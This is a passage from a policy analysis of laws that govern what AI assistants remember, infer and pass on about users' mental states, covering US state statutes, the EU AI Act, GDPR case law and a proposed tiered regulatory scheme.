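Farahany and Ienca also object to laws that protect recordings but not what companies infer from them. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* they warn that a company could combine neural information with other digital data and sell its conclusions about someone's mental health or politics. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, want protection against inferences about mental states across all technologies. Oxley founded and runs Synchron, a brain implant company that stands to gain if implants face no stricter rules than phones. His financial interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

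Deciding which systems to cover is difficult because almost any data can support an inference. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) retells the story of how the American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The shoppers thought they were revealing only which products they liked. The paper also cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred attributes including health, religion and sexual orientation from other information about people.

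Solove argues that privacy law has a problem whether or not it counts inferences as sensitive data. If it ignores them, a company can promise not to collect health data and then infer it from a shopping list. If it counts them, the company can hardly tell which of its data is sensitive, since any item might contribute to a sensitive inference that nobody has thought to draw yet. EU law has moved some way towards counting them. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer the orientation from the name. A court that applied this reasoning to an assistant might treat eighteen months of chats as sensitive from the first day.

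A drafter can avoid much of this problem by applying the rule to inferences that someone has made, or set up software to make, rather than to data that could support them. An operator may not know everything that could be inferred from its logs, but it can find out whether its software has described a user as "probably depressed". Colorado and Delaware already regulate sensitive inferences in roughly this way.

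Consent remains a problem even then, because the model that writes an assistant's notes can write almost anything. An operator would have to decide beforehand which kinds of conclusion the software may record, block the rest, and ask the user about the ones it wants to keep. That is more work than adding a paragraph to a privacy notice, but operators can do it.

An inference trigger could also make guesses seem more reliable than they are. If a statute calls the note "mental data", an employer may take it for a fact about the employee's mind, though the published tests suggest that it would often be wrong. The statute should therefore call such inferences claims about a person.

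### What someone does with the conclusion

The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for a use trigger. Its author, José M. Muñoz, is mainly concerned with neuroscientists, who face different definitions of neurodata in different states when they collect or share recordings. A rule about uses would let a laboratory study brain recordings freely and still stop a company from exploiting them. Muñoz contributed to a brief on Girardi's side in the Chilean headset case and thinks researchers should learn from the court's decision. The case gives the argument some support, since the judges objected to research that Girardi had never specifically approved.

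A use trigger also applies to the employer in version B whatever the note was based on. It lets a legislature ban a practice such as timing sales to a person's low moods without defining a mental state, and it covers assistants that react to a mood but keep no record of it. Horiuchi calls a rule limited to uses the most serious alternative to an inference trigger, and accepts that it should prevail wherever a legislature can define the harmful act directly and name who is responsible for it.

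The drawback is that by the time an employer acts on the note, it may have sat in the operator's records for a year and passed through several companies. The employee may never find out why the promotion went to somebody else. Duties to show people their notes, correct mistakes and restrict transfers therefore have to start when the note is created. In the headset case, Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after a customer had deleted the account, The Transmitter reports, and the court ordered the company to erase Girardi's data without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

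A legislature can also pick the wrong use, as Colorado arguably did by limiting its neural data provision to identification.

Solove favours an approach closer to a use trigger than to the others. According to Schneier's summary in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), Solove would hold companies accountable for their conduct, much as the law does with food and drug companies, instead of relying on people to control their data. His proposals include strict data minimisation, fiduciary duties and liability for careless design or harmful algorithms. Because data minimisation applies from the moment of collection, this approach would take effect earlier than a rule that only bans particular uses.

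### Washington's health data act

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, already contains an inference trigger. It protects "consumer health data", which is personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. The definition expressly includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by algorithms or machine learning. The legislature had cases like Target's in mind, but the definition also fits the depression note well, since none of the facts behind the note is health information.

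Under the act, a company needs consent to collect such data unless it must do so to provide a product or service the person requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year.

An operator in version A would probably claim the exception for necessity, arguing that the user asked for a helpful assistant and that a considerate tone is part of being helpful. That claim is open to dispute, because the assistant can be polite without assessing the user psychologically. In version B, the operator would need the user's consent to pass the note to the employer. In version C, the operator shares nothing, but secretly timing sales appeals would probably still breach the act, which also bars a company from using health data for undisclosed purposes unless the person agrees.

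The act covers information about a person's health but no other information about their mind, and it excludes people acting in an employment context. A worker whose employer supplies the assistant might therefore have less protection than someone who subscribes to the same product at home, even though the worker has more to fear from the employer.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and school

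One ban in the EU's AI Act depends on both what a system infers and where it is used. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article that sets out the ban does not specify what data the system must use, so on a plain reading it would cover software that judges an employee's mood from their emails.

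The European Commission reads the ban more narrowly. Elsewhere the act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban, so they leave out the analysis of what people write but include the analysis of how they type. On this reading, the ban stops an employer from using software to infer stress from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words.

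The narrow reading, which limits the ban to biometric data, has some support. It gives the same idea the same meaning throughout the act, and the act's preamble discusses emotion inference in connection with biometric data. But legislators had defined a term that was limited to biometric data, and they chose not to use it in the ban. One of their reasons for the ban was doubt about whether emotion inference works at all, and the evidence gives no reason to doubt it less when the data is text. As Horiuchi points out, the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has the final word. Until it rules, a company can treat text as outside the ban, and a drafter who copies the provision should add the words "from any kind of data".

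Version B may come under another part of the act. Software intended for promotion decisions or for evaluating workers counts as high-risk and is subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A general assistant is not intended for promotion decisions, but an employer who uses one for them can take on its provider's duties.

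### Horiuchi's combined scheme

Horiuchi's proposal of August 2026 uses all three triggers for different jobs. An inference brings a system under the rule, its use mostly determines how strict the rule is, and the source can add duties. The rule covers a system only if three conditions hold:

1. Software produces or materially shapes some representation of a person, such as a score, label, profile or alert, or someone has configured it to do so.
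2. Someone presents or uses the representation as evidence of how the person thinks, feels, remembers, intends or decides, or of their psychological make-up.
3. The representation is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

The rule can apply even if the representation is inaccurate and has harmed nobody. It still covers a company that calls a mood estimate an "engagement score" but treats the score as a measure of mood. A system is not covered merely because it could draw an inference, which avoids the overly broad side of Solove's bind. The rule also excludes guesses that people make without software, like the friend's. A spelling assistant is exempt until it turns the user's history into a depression or personality profile.

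The conditions are harder to apply to a language model that keeps no notes. Suppose it answers a gloomy message gently. Horiuchi excludes the mere prediction of the next word, but includes a temporary output that guides an immediate action. Whether the model has formed a representation of the user's mood depends on its internal workings, which an operator could dispute for years. A legislature that does not want to regulate every tactful reply should exempt adaptation within a single conversation and apply the rule to what the system keeps or passes on. Bans on manipulation would then have to be separate, so that the exemption did not cover manipulation within a conversation.

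Duties begin at different stages. Some apply before the software infers anything, if the operator has set it up to seek an inference, for example by steering conversations towards revealing answers. Others begin when the software produces the note, and more follow when someone uses it. Later consent does not excuse earlier hidden questioning. Companies also have to keep what Horiuchi calls "interactional provenance", a record of the task, the prompts and the setting in which the software reached its conclusion. An employer could then see that the depression note came from chats about email and holidays, and that nobody had tested the method on employees.

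Seven questions then decide how strict the duties are:

1. Do the three conditions hold? If not, the scheme does not apply.
2. Does the system act on the person in a closed loop without their consent?
3. Is the questioning, the inference or its use hidden from the person at the time?
4. Does it feed a major decision, such as one about employment, education, insurance, credit, health care or policing?
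5. Would refusing cost the person a lot, because the organisation controls something they need and there is no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a heightened risk? Examples are an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring, disclosure of a sensitive trait to a third party, and a user who is vulnerable because of age, health or dependence on an institution.
7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious mistake that is hard to undo?

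In a closed loop, the software keeps updating its estimate of the person and uses it to choose the next intervention without a human decision. To qualify, the intervention must also be able to materially override or redirect the person's movement, treatment, communication or reflection about an important choice. A device that adjusts brain stimulation to a patient's estimated mood could qualify, but changes to the wording or pace of a chat normally do not.

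A non-consensual closed loop is presumptively prohibited, which means that the organisation may not proceed unless it proves a narrow legal exception. The other route to prohibition combines several conditions:

prohibited if (hidden or costly to refuse) and (core attribute) and (major decision or personalised manipulation)

Core attributes include mental health, religious or political commitments, intentions, and personality traits that reveal a vulnerability. The conclusion that an employee is about to resign counts because it concerns an intention, although Washington's act and Delaware's list of sensitive categories do not cover it. Personalised manipulation means that the software infers a person's weakness and adapts to it in order to impair their reflective choice.

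Permitted systems fall into three tiers. Tier 3 covers systems used in major decisions, those that seriously disadvantage people who refuse them, and those that could make serious and lasting mistakes. Tier 2 covers other systems with heightened risk, and Tier 1 covers everything else. A mood diary that runs on the user's own phone and soon deletes its results is typical of Tier 1. Its provider must explain what the software estimates and how uncertain those estimates are, allow deletion, and send nothing to others by default.

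### The three versions under the scheme

The table applies the seven questions to the depression note. Some answers depend on facts that the example leaves open.

| Question | Version A: gentler tone | Version B: promotion decision | Version C: timed sales appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about an identifiable person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed loop without consent | No | No | Probably not |
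| Hidden from the user | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Major decision | No | Yes | No |
| Costly to refuse | No | Depends on the employer | No |
| Heightened risk | Yes, continuous monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Serious and lasting mistake | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| Result | Tier 2 | Tier 3, or prohibited if refusal is costly | Presumptively prohibited |

Version A is in Tier 2 because reading someone's mail and messages for eighteen months is continuous monitoring. The operator must get explicit permission, renew it, and limit how long it keeps the note. It must also test how accurate such notes are for different groups of users, and let the user correct the note or switch off the adaptation. If the operator never mentioned the note, it would be breaching its duty to get permission, but the scheme would not prohibit version A because it involves no major decision or manipulation.

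Version B is in Tier 3 only if the employer is open about using the note and employees can refuse without much disadvantage. If refusing would put them at a serious disadvantage, the employer meets every condition for prohibition, because depression concerns mental health and a promotion is a major decision. Few employees could be sure that refusing would not count against them, so in practice many arrangements like version B would be prohibited.

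An employer who stays in Tier 3 must validate the inference for promotion decisions, submit to independent review, and give a human reviewer real authority to disregard the note. Where feasible, employees must have an equivalent route to promotion without any inference about their minds, and a body such as a works council must be able to look for patterns across the workforce. On the published evidence, a depression classifier would have little chance of passing the validation, and it is doubtful that depression is relevant to whether an employee deserves promotion.

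The operator in version C hides what it is doing, the inference concerns mental health, and the sales appeals exploit a weakness that the software has inferred. The word "designed" in Horiuchi's definition of manipulation leaves a gap, because software that tries offers at different times and learns which ones sell could learn to make offers on users' worst evenings without anyone at the company intending it. A drafter could close this gap by covering systems that the operator knows, or should know, have that effect. An operator can also avoid the prohibition by telling users plainly that it times offers to their moods and ensuring that they lose nothing by refusing. The practice then drops to Tier 2, where it is lawful with explicit permission, though some legislatures will want to ban it anyway.

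The same scoring of an employee from headset recordings would also be in Tier 3, since the data source alone does not change the tier. Sensors that are invasive or closely integrated with the body do add duties. An employer who used an implant would have to show that it was necessary and provide for its safe removal. Horiuchi's answer to the defenders of neuro-exceptionalism is to keep the special safeguards they want for implants and reject only their claim that text needs no safeguards.

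### Weak science and arbitrary lines

Critics may object that a legal category of mental-state inference will make weak science respectable. Once a statute describes how to process a depression score lawfully, vendors can advertise that their scores comply, and buyers may conclude that the scores work. Horiuchi replies that coverage by the rule is not evidence that an inference is accurate or admissible. An employee can contest the note without conceding that it describes a real mental state, and an organisation that cannot justify a score must stop using it.

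The reply is legally sound, but buyers may not understand it, because companies regularly present compliance as a sign of quality. The statute could reduce this confusion by forbidding vendors to advertise compliance as proof of accuracy, and by banning the inferences with the poorest scientific support in settings where mistakes do the most damage, roughly as the EU did for inferring emotions at work. No one could mistake a ban for an endorsement, but it would also block any better method developed later.

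The objection that the tiers are arbitrary is harder to answer, and Horiuchi largely accepts it. The thresholds are a provisional, untested legal design, and experience might show that two or four tiers work better than three. Phrases such as "substantial disadvantage" need judgement, and companies will judge in their own favour. Horiuchi would make them record the reasons for each answer and revisit it when circumstances change. Every legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a speed limit of 50 is useful even though 52 would have worked as well. But a driver can check a speedometer, while an operator has no comparable way to tell whether its monitoring is "continuous".

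Running the scheme also takes resources. Horiuchi says that a jurisdiction without competent reviewers should not authorise high-risk practices merely because it has a decision tree. A small regulator could adopt the three-condition trigger and the two prohibitions, which need the least technical judgement, and give every other covered system the same short list of duties. It would distinguish somewhat less precisely between version A and an open version B, but it could add the tiers later, once it had seen which systems companies were registering and which people complained about.

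## Limits on what an assistant remembers, infers and passes on

Once a rule covers the assistant in the example, four choices determine what its operator may do with the depression note: what the assistant may carry from one conversation into the next, what its software may conclude about the user, who else may receive or exploit those conclusions, and what the user can see, correct and delete. Legislators have only just begun to write rules on memory, and the two most detailed rules protect minors. The adult in the example still depends mostly on general privacy law.

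### New York's twelve-hour rule

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, bars operators from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the features concern how a chatbot talks to a child, but one concerns memory. A chatbot may not use information about the user's mental or physical health or well-being, or about "matters personal to the user", that it acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

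Each time limit closes a loophole in the other. If the act limited only sessions, an operator could keep one session open for a month. If it limited only hours, a chatbot could bring up what a child confided in the morning when the child logs back in after lunch. The act does not define a session, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, so it is not yet clear whether closing the app for five minutes ends one.

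The act covers companions and any other generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, including general-purpose assistants. It exempts customer service bots, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally. The ban applies to every user until the operator has checked that the user is an adult, so adults who refuse an age check will get an assistant without memory.

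The rule's supporters see memory mainly as a cause of attachment. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the non-profit that backed the bill, lists user data, personification and emotional engagement as ways of simulating companionship. In 2025, New York had already made keeping user information across sessions part of its definition of an AI companion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The evidence that memory causes attachment is thin. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, though the participants were adults.

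The rule is easier to defend as a privacy measure, since children tell chatbots things they would hate to see again, but it protects their privacy only in part. According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The memory clause, however, only limits what the chatbot uses during an interaction. It does not require an operator to delete anything, so the transcript can stay on the operator's servers.

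The phrase "acquired from the user" may also leave out inferences, such as the depression note in the example. If the user were 16, the operator could argue that it had generated the note itself rather than acquired it from the user. A court might well answer that using the note means using the messages behind it, but a drafter can avoid the argument by writing "acquired from, or inferred about, the user". "Matters personal to the user" is vaguer still, since people could disagree about whether it covers a favourite football team. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several of the act's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

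### California dropped its 48-hour rule

The 25 June 2026 version of California's SB 1119, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have put children's chatbots into an "ephemeral mode" by default. Operators would have had to permanently delete conversation histories, logs and personal inputs within 48 hours of each interaction, unless a parent agreed to persistent memory.

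The legislature removed the 48-hour deadline before passing the bill. The chaptered text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires operators to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default from 1 July 2027, and only a parent with a linked account can switch it on. The rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store old conversations for the teenager to continue, as long as it does not build a durable profile from them. It also seems that an operator may give these users memory by default if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening its safety measures, for example by stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk about topics the operator has classed as risky.

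AB 2023, by Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had almost the same aims as SB 1119 and went through the legislature at the same time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) treated SB 1119 as its companion. Both bills built on a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed earlier in the year and then abandoned. They are easy to confuse because the committee's analysis of SB 1119 includes an authors' statement about AB 2023. SB 1119 is the one to cite because it became Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026 on 10 September.

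The definition of persistent memory also changed between the prints, which matters for derived notes. In June, it meant a chatbot's use of "information or analysis" from earlier conversations. The enacted definition is the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". An operator could argue that a two-word note is not a prior conversation. The better reading is that a summary incorporates whatever it summarises, but the June wording ruled out that argument, and anyone borrowing California's text should restore "analysis".

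### The peanut allergy

In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The New York law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. Brinsa thinks this example should trouble even the law's supporters.

Suppose the child mentions the allergy at 5 p.m. on Monday and asks about the candy bar ten minutes later in the same session, again on Tuesday afternoon, and again on Friday. No parent has changed any settings.

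| Rule | Monday, 5.10 p.m. | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | May use the allergy | May not | May not |
| California, SB 1119, June print | May use it | Unclear | Operator has deleted it |
| California, SB 1119, enacted | May use it | May use it for safety | May use it for safety |

The New York chatbot fails both tests on Tuesday because the information is 23 hours old and comes from a previous session. The act has no safety exception, and a parent cannot switch the rule off. The June print is unclear for Tuesday because it required deletion within 48 hours but did not expressly bar the chatbot from using the information before then. The enacted California text excludes from persistent memory any use of information "necessary to ensure the childs safety", and a warning about peanuts clearly qualifies.

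New York's rule does less damage here than it first appears to, because the chatbot can tell every child who asks that the bar contains peanuts and that people with allergies should avoid it, without using personal information. This works for a well-known allergen, but less well for a child whose medicine reacts badly with grapefruit, because a chatbot cannot attach every possible warning to every snack. A parent might also get around the ban by entering the allergy in the account settings, since the operator would then have acquired the information from the parent, but a cautious operator will not want to rely on that.

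California's exception, by contrast, is too broad. An operator could argue that remembering that a child is lonely, or cries at night, is necessary for "safety". The exception also permits the warning without requiring it, so an operator that turns off all memory for children complies in both states even though its chatbot does not give the warning. A narrower exception would let the chatbot use a remembered fact only to warn the user about a physical danger. It would still cover the allergy, but it would not let the operator adapt the chatbot's personality to a child's moods.

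### Limits on storage and limits on use

New York ended up with a limit on use, and California nearly adopted a limit on storage. Under a use limit, the record still exists, so thieves can steal it, a court can order its release, and the operator's advertising department can read it unless another rule prevents this. A storage limit prevents all of these, as well as uses the drafter never thought of.

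Deletion can destroy evidence, though, such as the transcripts parents need to find out what a chatbot told their child. The enacted California act requires an operator to preserve, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat or knows that a child died or was seriously harmed after using the chatbot. Under a strict 48-hour rule, the operator could have lawfully erased those conversations before anyone knew to ask for them.

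Use limits are also harder for outsiders to verify. A researcher can tell a chatbot about an allergy, wait thirteen hours and see whether it brings the allergy up, but would find it much harder to detect a slightly gentler tone.

For children, a short storage limit with an exception for incidents seems the stronger rule, because an 18-year-old gains little from an assistant still storing what they confided at ten. For adults, a forced 48-hour limit would delete history that many people want to keep. It is more useful to limit how that history is used, so that the assistant may use it to help the user but the operator must ask before using it for anything else. *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a one-page summary of a federal bill from Senator Markey's office, describes a rule between these two, under which chatbots could personalise replies to minors using only recently collected data.

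### What the software may conclude

The memory rules mostly leave open what an assistant may infer. California's act comes closest to setting a limit, because it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "attempting to diagnose" a child's mental health unless regulators have approved it as a medical device. The same act expects operators to act when they determine that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, which requires drawing a conclusion about the child's mind. The two duties are compatible if the software may assess immediate danger and respond but may not write a diagnosis into the child's profile, though the act does not say this as clearly.

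In Europe the GDPR applies to conclusions about adults as well. It has no separate category for inferences, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts. Writing the depression note is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour.

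Profiling is lawful if the operator has a legal basis. The easiest one to claim is "legitimate interests", which requires the operator to weigh its interests against the user's but not to ask the user first. Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, including health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Processing these is forbidden unless an exception applies, and the realistic one for a commercial assistant is explicit consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, so an operator cannot avoid it by showing that its depression classifier is usually wrong.

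As with Delaware's list, much of what an assistant can infer about a mind falls outside these categories. These notes could all come from the same eighteen months of messages:

| Note in the assistant's memory | Special category? |
|---|---|
| "Probably depressed" | Yes, health |
| "Low mood on 40 of the last 60 evenings" | Probably, because it suggests a health condition |
| "Irritable this morning" | Probably not |
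| "Lonely; responds well to praise" | Probably not |
| "Likely to resign by spring" | No |
| "Buys more after 11 p.m." | Not on its face |
| "Votes for the Greens" | Yes, political opinions |

No court has said how many evenings of low mood an operator can record before the record becomes health data, so operators have an incentive to choose their labels carefully. In version C, the operator could replace "probably depressed" with "buys more after 11 p.m." and claim that it needs only legitimate interests as its legal basis. This might fail, because the Court has considered what data can reveal as well as what a company calls it. Users also have an absolute right to object to direct marketing and to profiling connected with it, but they can't object to version C if it is kept secret from them. A drafter who wants to protect moods should do so explicitly, for instance by adding "emotional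 state" to the sensitive category when software has inferred it and the operator keeps it.

The GDPR restricts important decisions that software makes alone, but an employer in version B can usually avoid this restriction easily by having a manager sign off on each promotion. The Court made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an operator that sold employers a "stability score" would be making the decision if managers nearly always followed it. The restriction does not apply if a manager seriously weighs the score against other evidence, although the employer must still justify processing health data.

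### Advertising based on conversations

Most operators have no reason to send the depression note to anybody, because they can make money from it themselves. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on its services. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said that it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for ads, and it did not at first apply the policy in the EU, the UK or South Korea. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model statute from an American privacy group, cites the announcement.

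Meta's list of excluded topics is close to the GDPR's special categories. Neither covers a user telling the chatbot that they are lonely, have just been through a break-up and cannot stop shopping.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not show them near topics such as mental health or politics. It also said the ads would not change the answers and advertisers would not see people's chats. OpenAI could choose ads based on the subject of the conversation and, if the user allowed personalisation, on past chats.

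These promises answer the fear of disclosure much better than the fear of exploitation, since version C involves no disclosure either.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026), an amended federal bill, contains a finding that chatbot advertising may be woven into responses, or may steer users towards products because of how developers trained the model. This finding is a legislator's assertion, not a measurement. Steering through training would be a problem for any rule that relies on labels, because a trained preference for one brand of running shoe would affect every answer about shoes without producing a separate ad to label.

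California's act takes a workable middle course for children. It forbids operators to sell personal information from a child's chats or use it to target ads at the child. It allows labelled ads based on the child's age, rough location, device, and any interest in goods the child has expressed in the current session, but the operator may not build a profile from any of this. For example, an operator can show an ad for football boots to a child who asks about them, but cannot show the child diet products because they said last week that they hate how they look.

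### Utah's rule for mental health chatbots

Utah has a stricter rule that protects adults but covers fewer products. HB 452, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts among the first wave of chatbot laws in 2025, covers "mental health chatbots". These are generative AI systems that hold conversations like a person's confidential conversations with a therapist, and that either are presented by the supplier as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or would be understood that way by a reasonable person.

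The supplier may not sell a user's messages or identifiable health information to third parties, or share them with third parties. There are exceptions for a health care provider who asks for the information with the user's consent, for a health plan if the user requests it, and for contractors the supplier needs to run the service. The supplier also may not use what the user types to choose which products to advertise or to customise how an ad appears.

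Because the rule covers everything the user types, nobody has to decide whether "I can't sleep" is health information. This is an advantage over laws that rely on lists of sensitive categories. The rule's weakness is that it does not protect a person who describes the same troubles to a general-purpose assistant, unless a reasonable person would think the assistant was offering therapy.

The advertising rule also has an exception that a drafter should not copy. It lets a supplier use a person's messages to decide whether to show an ad for the chatbot itself. A mental health app could rely on this exception to offer its premium plan at the moment a user typed something desperate. The ban on customising how an ad appears might still apply, but only if a court counted the timing as part of the presentation.

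### Training on conversations

Operators also use conversations to train later models. OpenAI has done this with consumer chats by default and has let users opt out. Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts the training text, which includes these transcripts. Unlike memory, training does not make the model recognise a particular user. However, a model sometimes memorises rare passages and can reproduce them for somebody else, and nobody can remove one person's influence from the parameters as cleanly as they can delete a row from a database.

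New York's memory clause probably does not restrict training, because it covers what a chatbot uses during an interaction with the user. California's act does not mention training but restricts it for children, because operators may use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law. Training a future model is hard to fit within those purposes, although operators will no doubt argue that it helps maintain the service. Utah legislators were more direct in a 2026 bill, HB 438, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as restricting the use of minors' data for AI training or advertising. A drafter should name training expressly and require consent before the operator trains on a conversation, since a user who objects afterwards can only stop future use.

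### Who else may receive the note

Under the GDPR, an operator that collects information for one purpose may not process it for an incompatible one. Helping someone with their email and informing their employer's promotion decisions are clearly incompatible purposes. The operator would need a new legal basis, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to much of what their employer asks for. Drafters in other jurisdictions can copy this principle in a sentence, which may be more useful than a long list of forbidden recipients.

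Some laws now favour passing information to parents. The June print of SB 1119 would have required operators to notify a parent within 12 hours if a linked child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The more cautious enacted version applies when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, rules out a notice that might put the child in serious danger, and lets the operator connect the child to a crisis line instead. The operator must also tell the child about the notice. These safeguards matter because the software will be wrong about some children, and because a few children are in distress because of a parent.

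An assistant that acts for its user can also pass on information without anyone at the operator deciding that it should. If the user asks it to move a meeting with human resources, it might draw on its memory and write that the user has been going through a low period. No existing memory rule directly addresses this. Operators could block health notes from outgoing messages by default, or show the user the exact text before sending it. People who get many such prompts approve them without reading them, so the default block is safer.

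### What the user can see and correct

EU users can demand a copy of their personal data, including the assistant's notes about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice added that people subject to automated decisions can require the company to explain, in terms they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

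California users can see inferences too, and ask a business to correct inaccurate information. Their right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information the business collected "from" them. An operator could argue that it made the depression note itself, so a user might be entitled to read and dispute the note but not to have it erased. This odd result was probably unintended.

Minnesota's privacy act lets people question the result of profiling behind important decisions, learn the reasons for it, and have the decision reconsidered if the data was wrong. It excludes people acting in an employment context, so the employee in version B cannot use it.

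Correcting an inference is harder than correcting an address. If the note reads "probably depressed, 60% confidence", the operator can reply that its software did produce that estimate, so the record is accurate. Arguing about whether the user is depressed would force them to disclose more about their health. A simpler rule would require the operator to delete a contested inference about a mental state unless it has a documented reason to keep it, such as an open safety incident. The rule would also bar the software from regenerating the inference from the same messages, since otherwise the note could soon reappear.

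If users would rather not know what the assistant has inferred about their health, the display can show only that the memory contains such an inference and let them open it or delete it unread.

### Why deleting a chat may leave the profile

When a user presses delete on a conversation, the transcript may disappear while several things made from it survive:

- saved notes and summaries
- the numerical index that lets the software find related passages
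- backups, and logs that the operator keeps to investigate abuse
- any model that the operator has already trained on the transcript
- copies that contractors or connected apps received

OpenAI has told ChatGPT users on its help pages that deleting a chat does not delete memories saved from it, and that they must remove both. The explanation is clear, but few people read help pages before deleting a chat.

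Running summaries cause the most stubborn problem. Suppose the software rewrites its summary of the user every week:

new summary = model(old summary + this week's chats)

Suppose an assistant rewrites its summary of a user every week. In week 3 the user describes a panic attack, and the summary records "anxious under pressure". By week 10, when the user deletes the chat, seven rewrites may have turned the phrase into "prefers low-stress tasks", and searching the summary for words from the deleted chat finds nothing. The reliable remedy is to discard the summary and rebuild it from the remaining chats, which the operator can do only if it still has them. An operator that erases transcripts after 30 days but keeps summaries indefinitely will look careful about privacy, but it will have no way to repair the profile.

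So a deletion rule should cover whatever the operator derived from a conversation, and should say what happens if the operator cannot separate that material from the rest. Each note could list the chats it draws on, so that deleting a chat triggers a review of the note. This fits the record of prompts and settings that Horiuchi would require anyway. A cruder option is to wipe the whole memory if the operator cannot trace a deleted chat's contribution. Users would lose some convenience, but operators would have a good reason to build the tracing.

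### Technical safeguards

Memory is one of the easier features to control because operators add it separately from the underlying language models. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes these models as "stateless". An operator can therefore switch memory off, shorten it or move it without retraining the model, and could comply with a law that required any of these changes.

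Keeping the model and its notes on the user's own device is the strongest protection against outsiders, because the operator then has nothing to sell, lose or hand over. But a phone runs smaller and weaker models than a data centre does, so many products send difficult requests to a server, along with whatever notes seem relevant. Encrypting messages in transit does not hide them from the server, which has to decrypt them to answer. Some companies now process requests on locked-down servers built to keep nothing afterwards, and Apple has published the software for its own so that researchers can check it. Local processing does not prevent version C, because software on the phone could time the subscription appeals just as well and report back only that the user had bought a subscription.

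Memory that expires leaves less to leak or misuse. The expiry period should run from the date of the conversation that supports a note. If it runs from the date the note was written, software that rewrites its notes every night can give them a new date each time, and nothing ever expires. Under a 30-day limit, a conclusion drawn from a conversation on 1 March would lapse at the end of the month unless the user said something new that supported it. The software's own earlier note would not count as support.

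An operator can also keep separate memory stores, so that an assistant helping with a work report has no access to what the user said about their marriage. OpenAI did something like this in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, a space whose conversations and memories it keeps apart from the rest of ChatGPT and does not use to train its main models. This works well for users who remember to use the right space, but most people will mention their insomnia in whatever conversation they have open. Software then has to recognise the remark as a health matter and move it, which requires the kind of inference that the separation was supposed to contain. New York's rule creates the same difficulty, because an operator has to identify a child's remarks about well-being before it can stop using them. Many operators will probably find it easier to turn off memory for minors altogether.

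Sorting by topic also misses notes like the one in the example, because the assistant reached its conclusion from short replies, cancelled plans and late messages, none of which a filter would send to the health store. Removing people's statements about themselves also did not stop Zaman and Garimella's model from profiling them. Separate stores therefore need a second check on what the software writes down, to stop it from saving a health conclusion in the work store even when every message behind it was about work.

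## Access to assistant records by courts, police and employers

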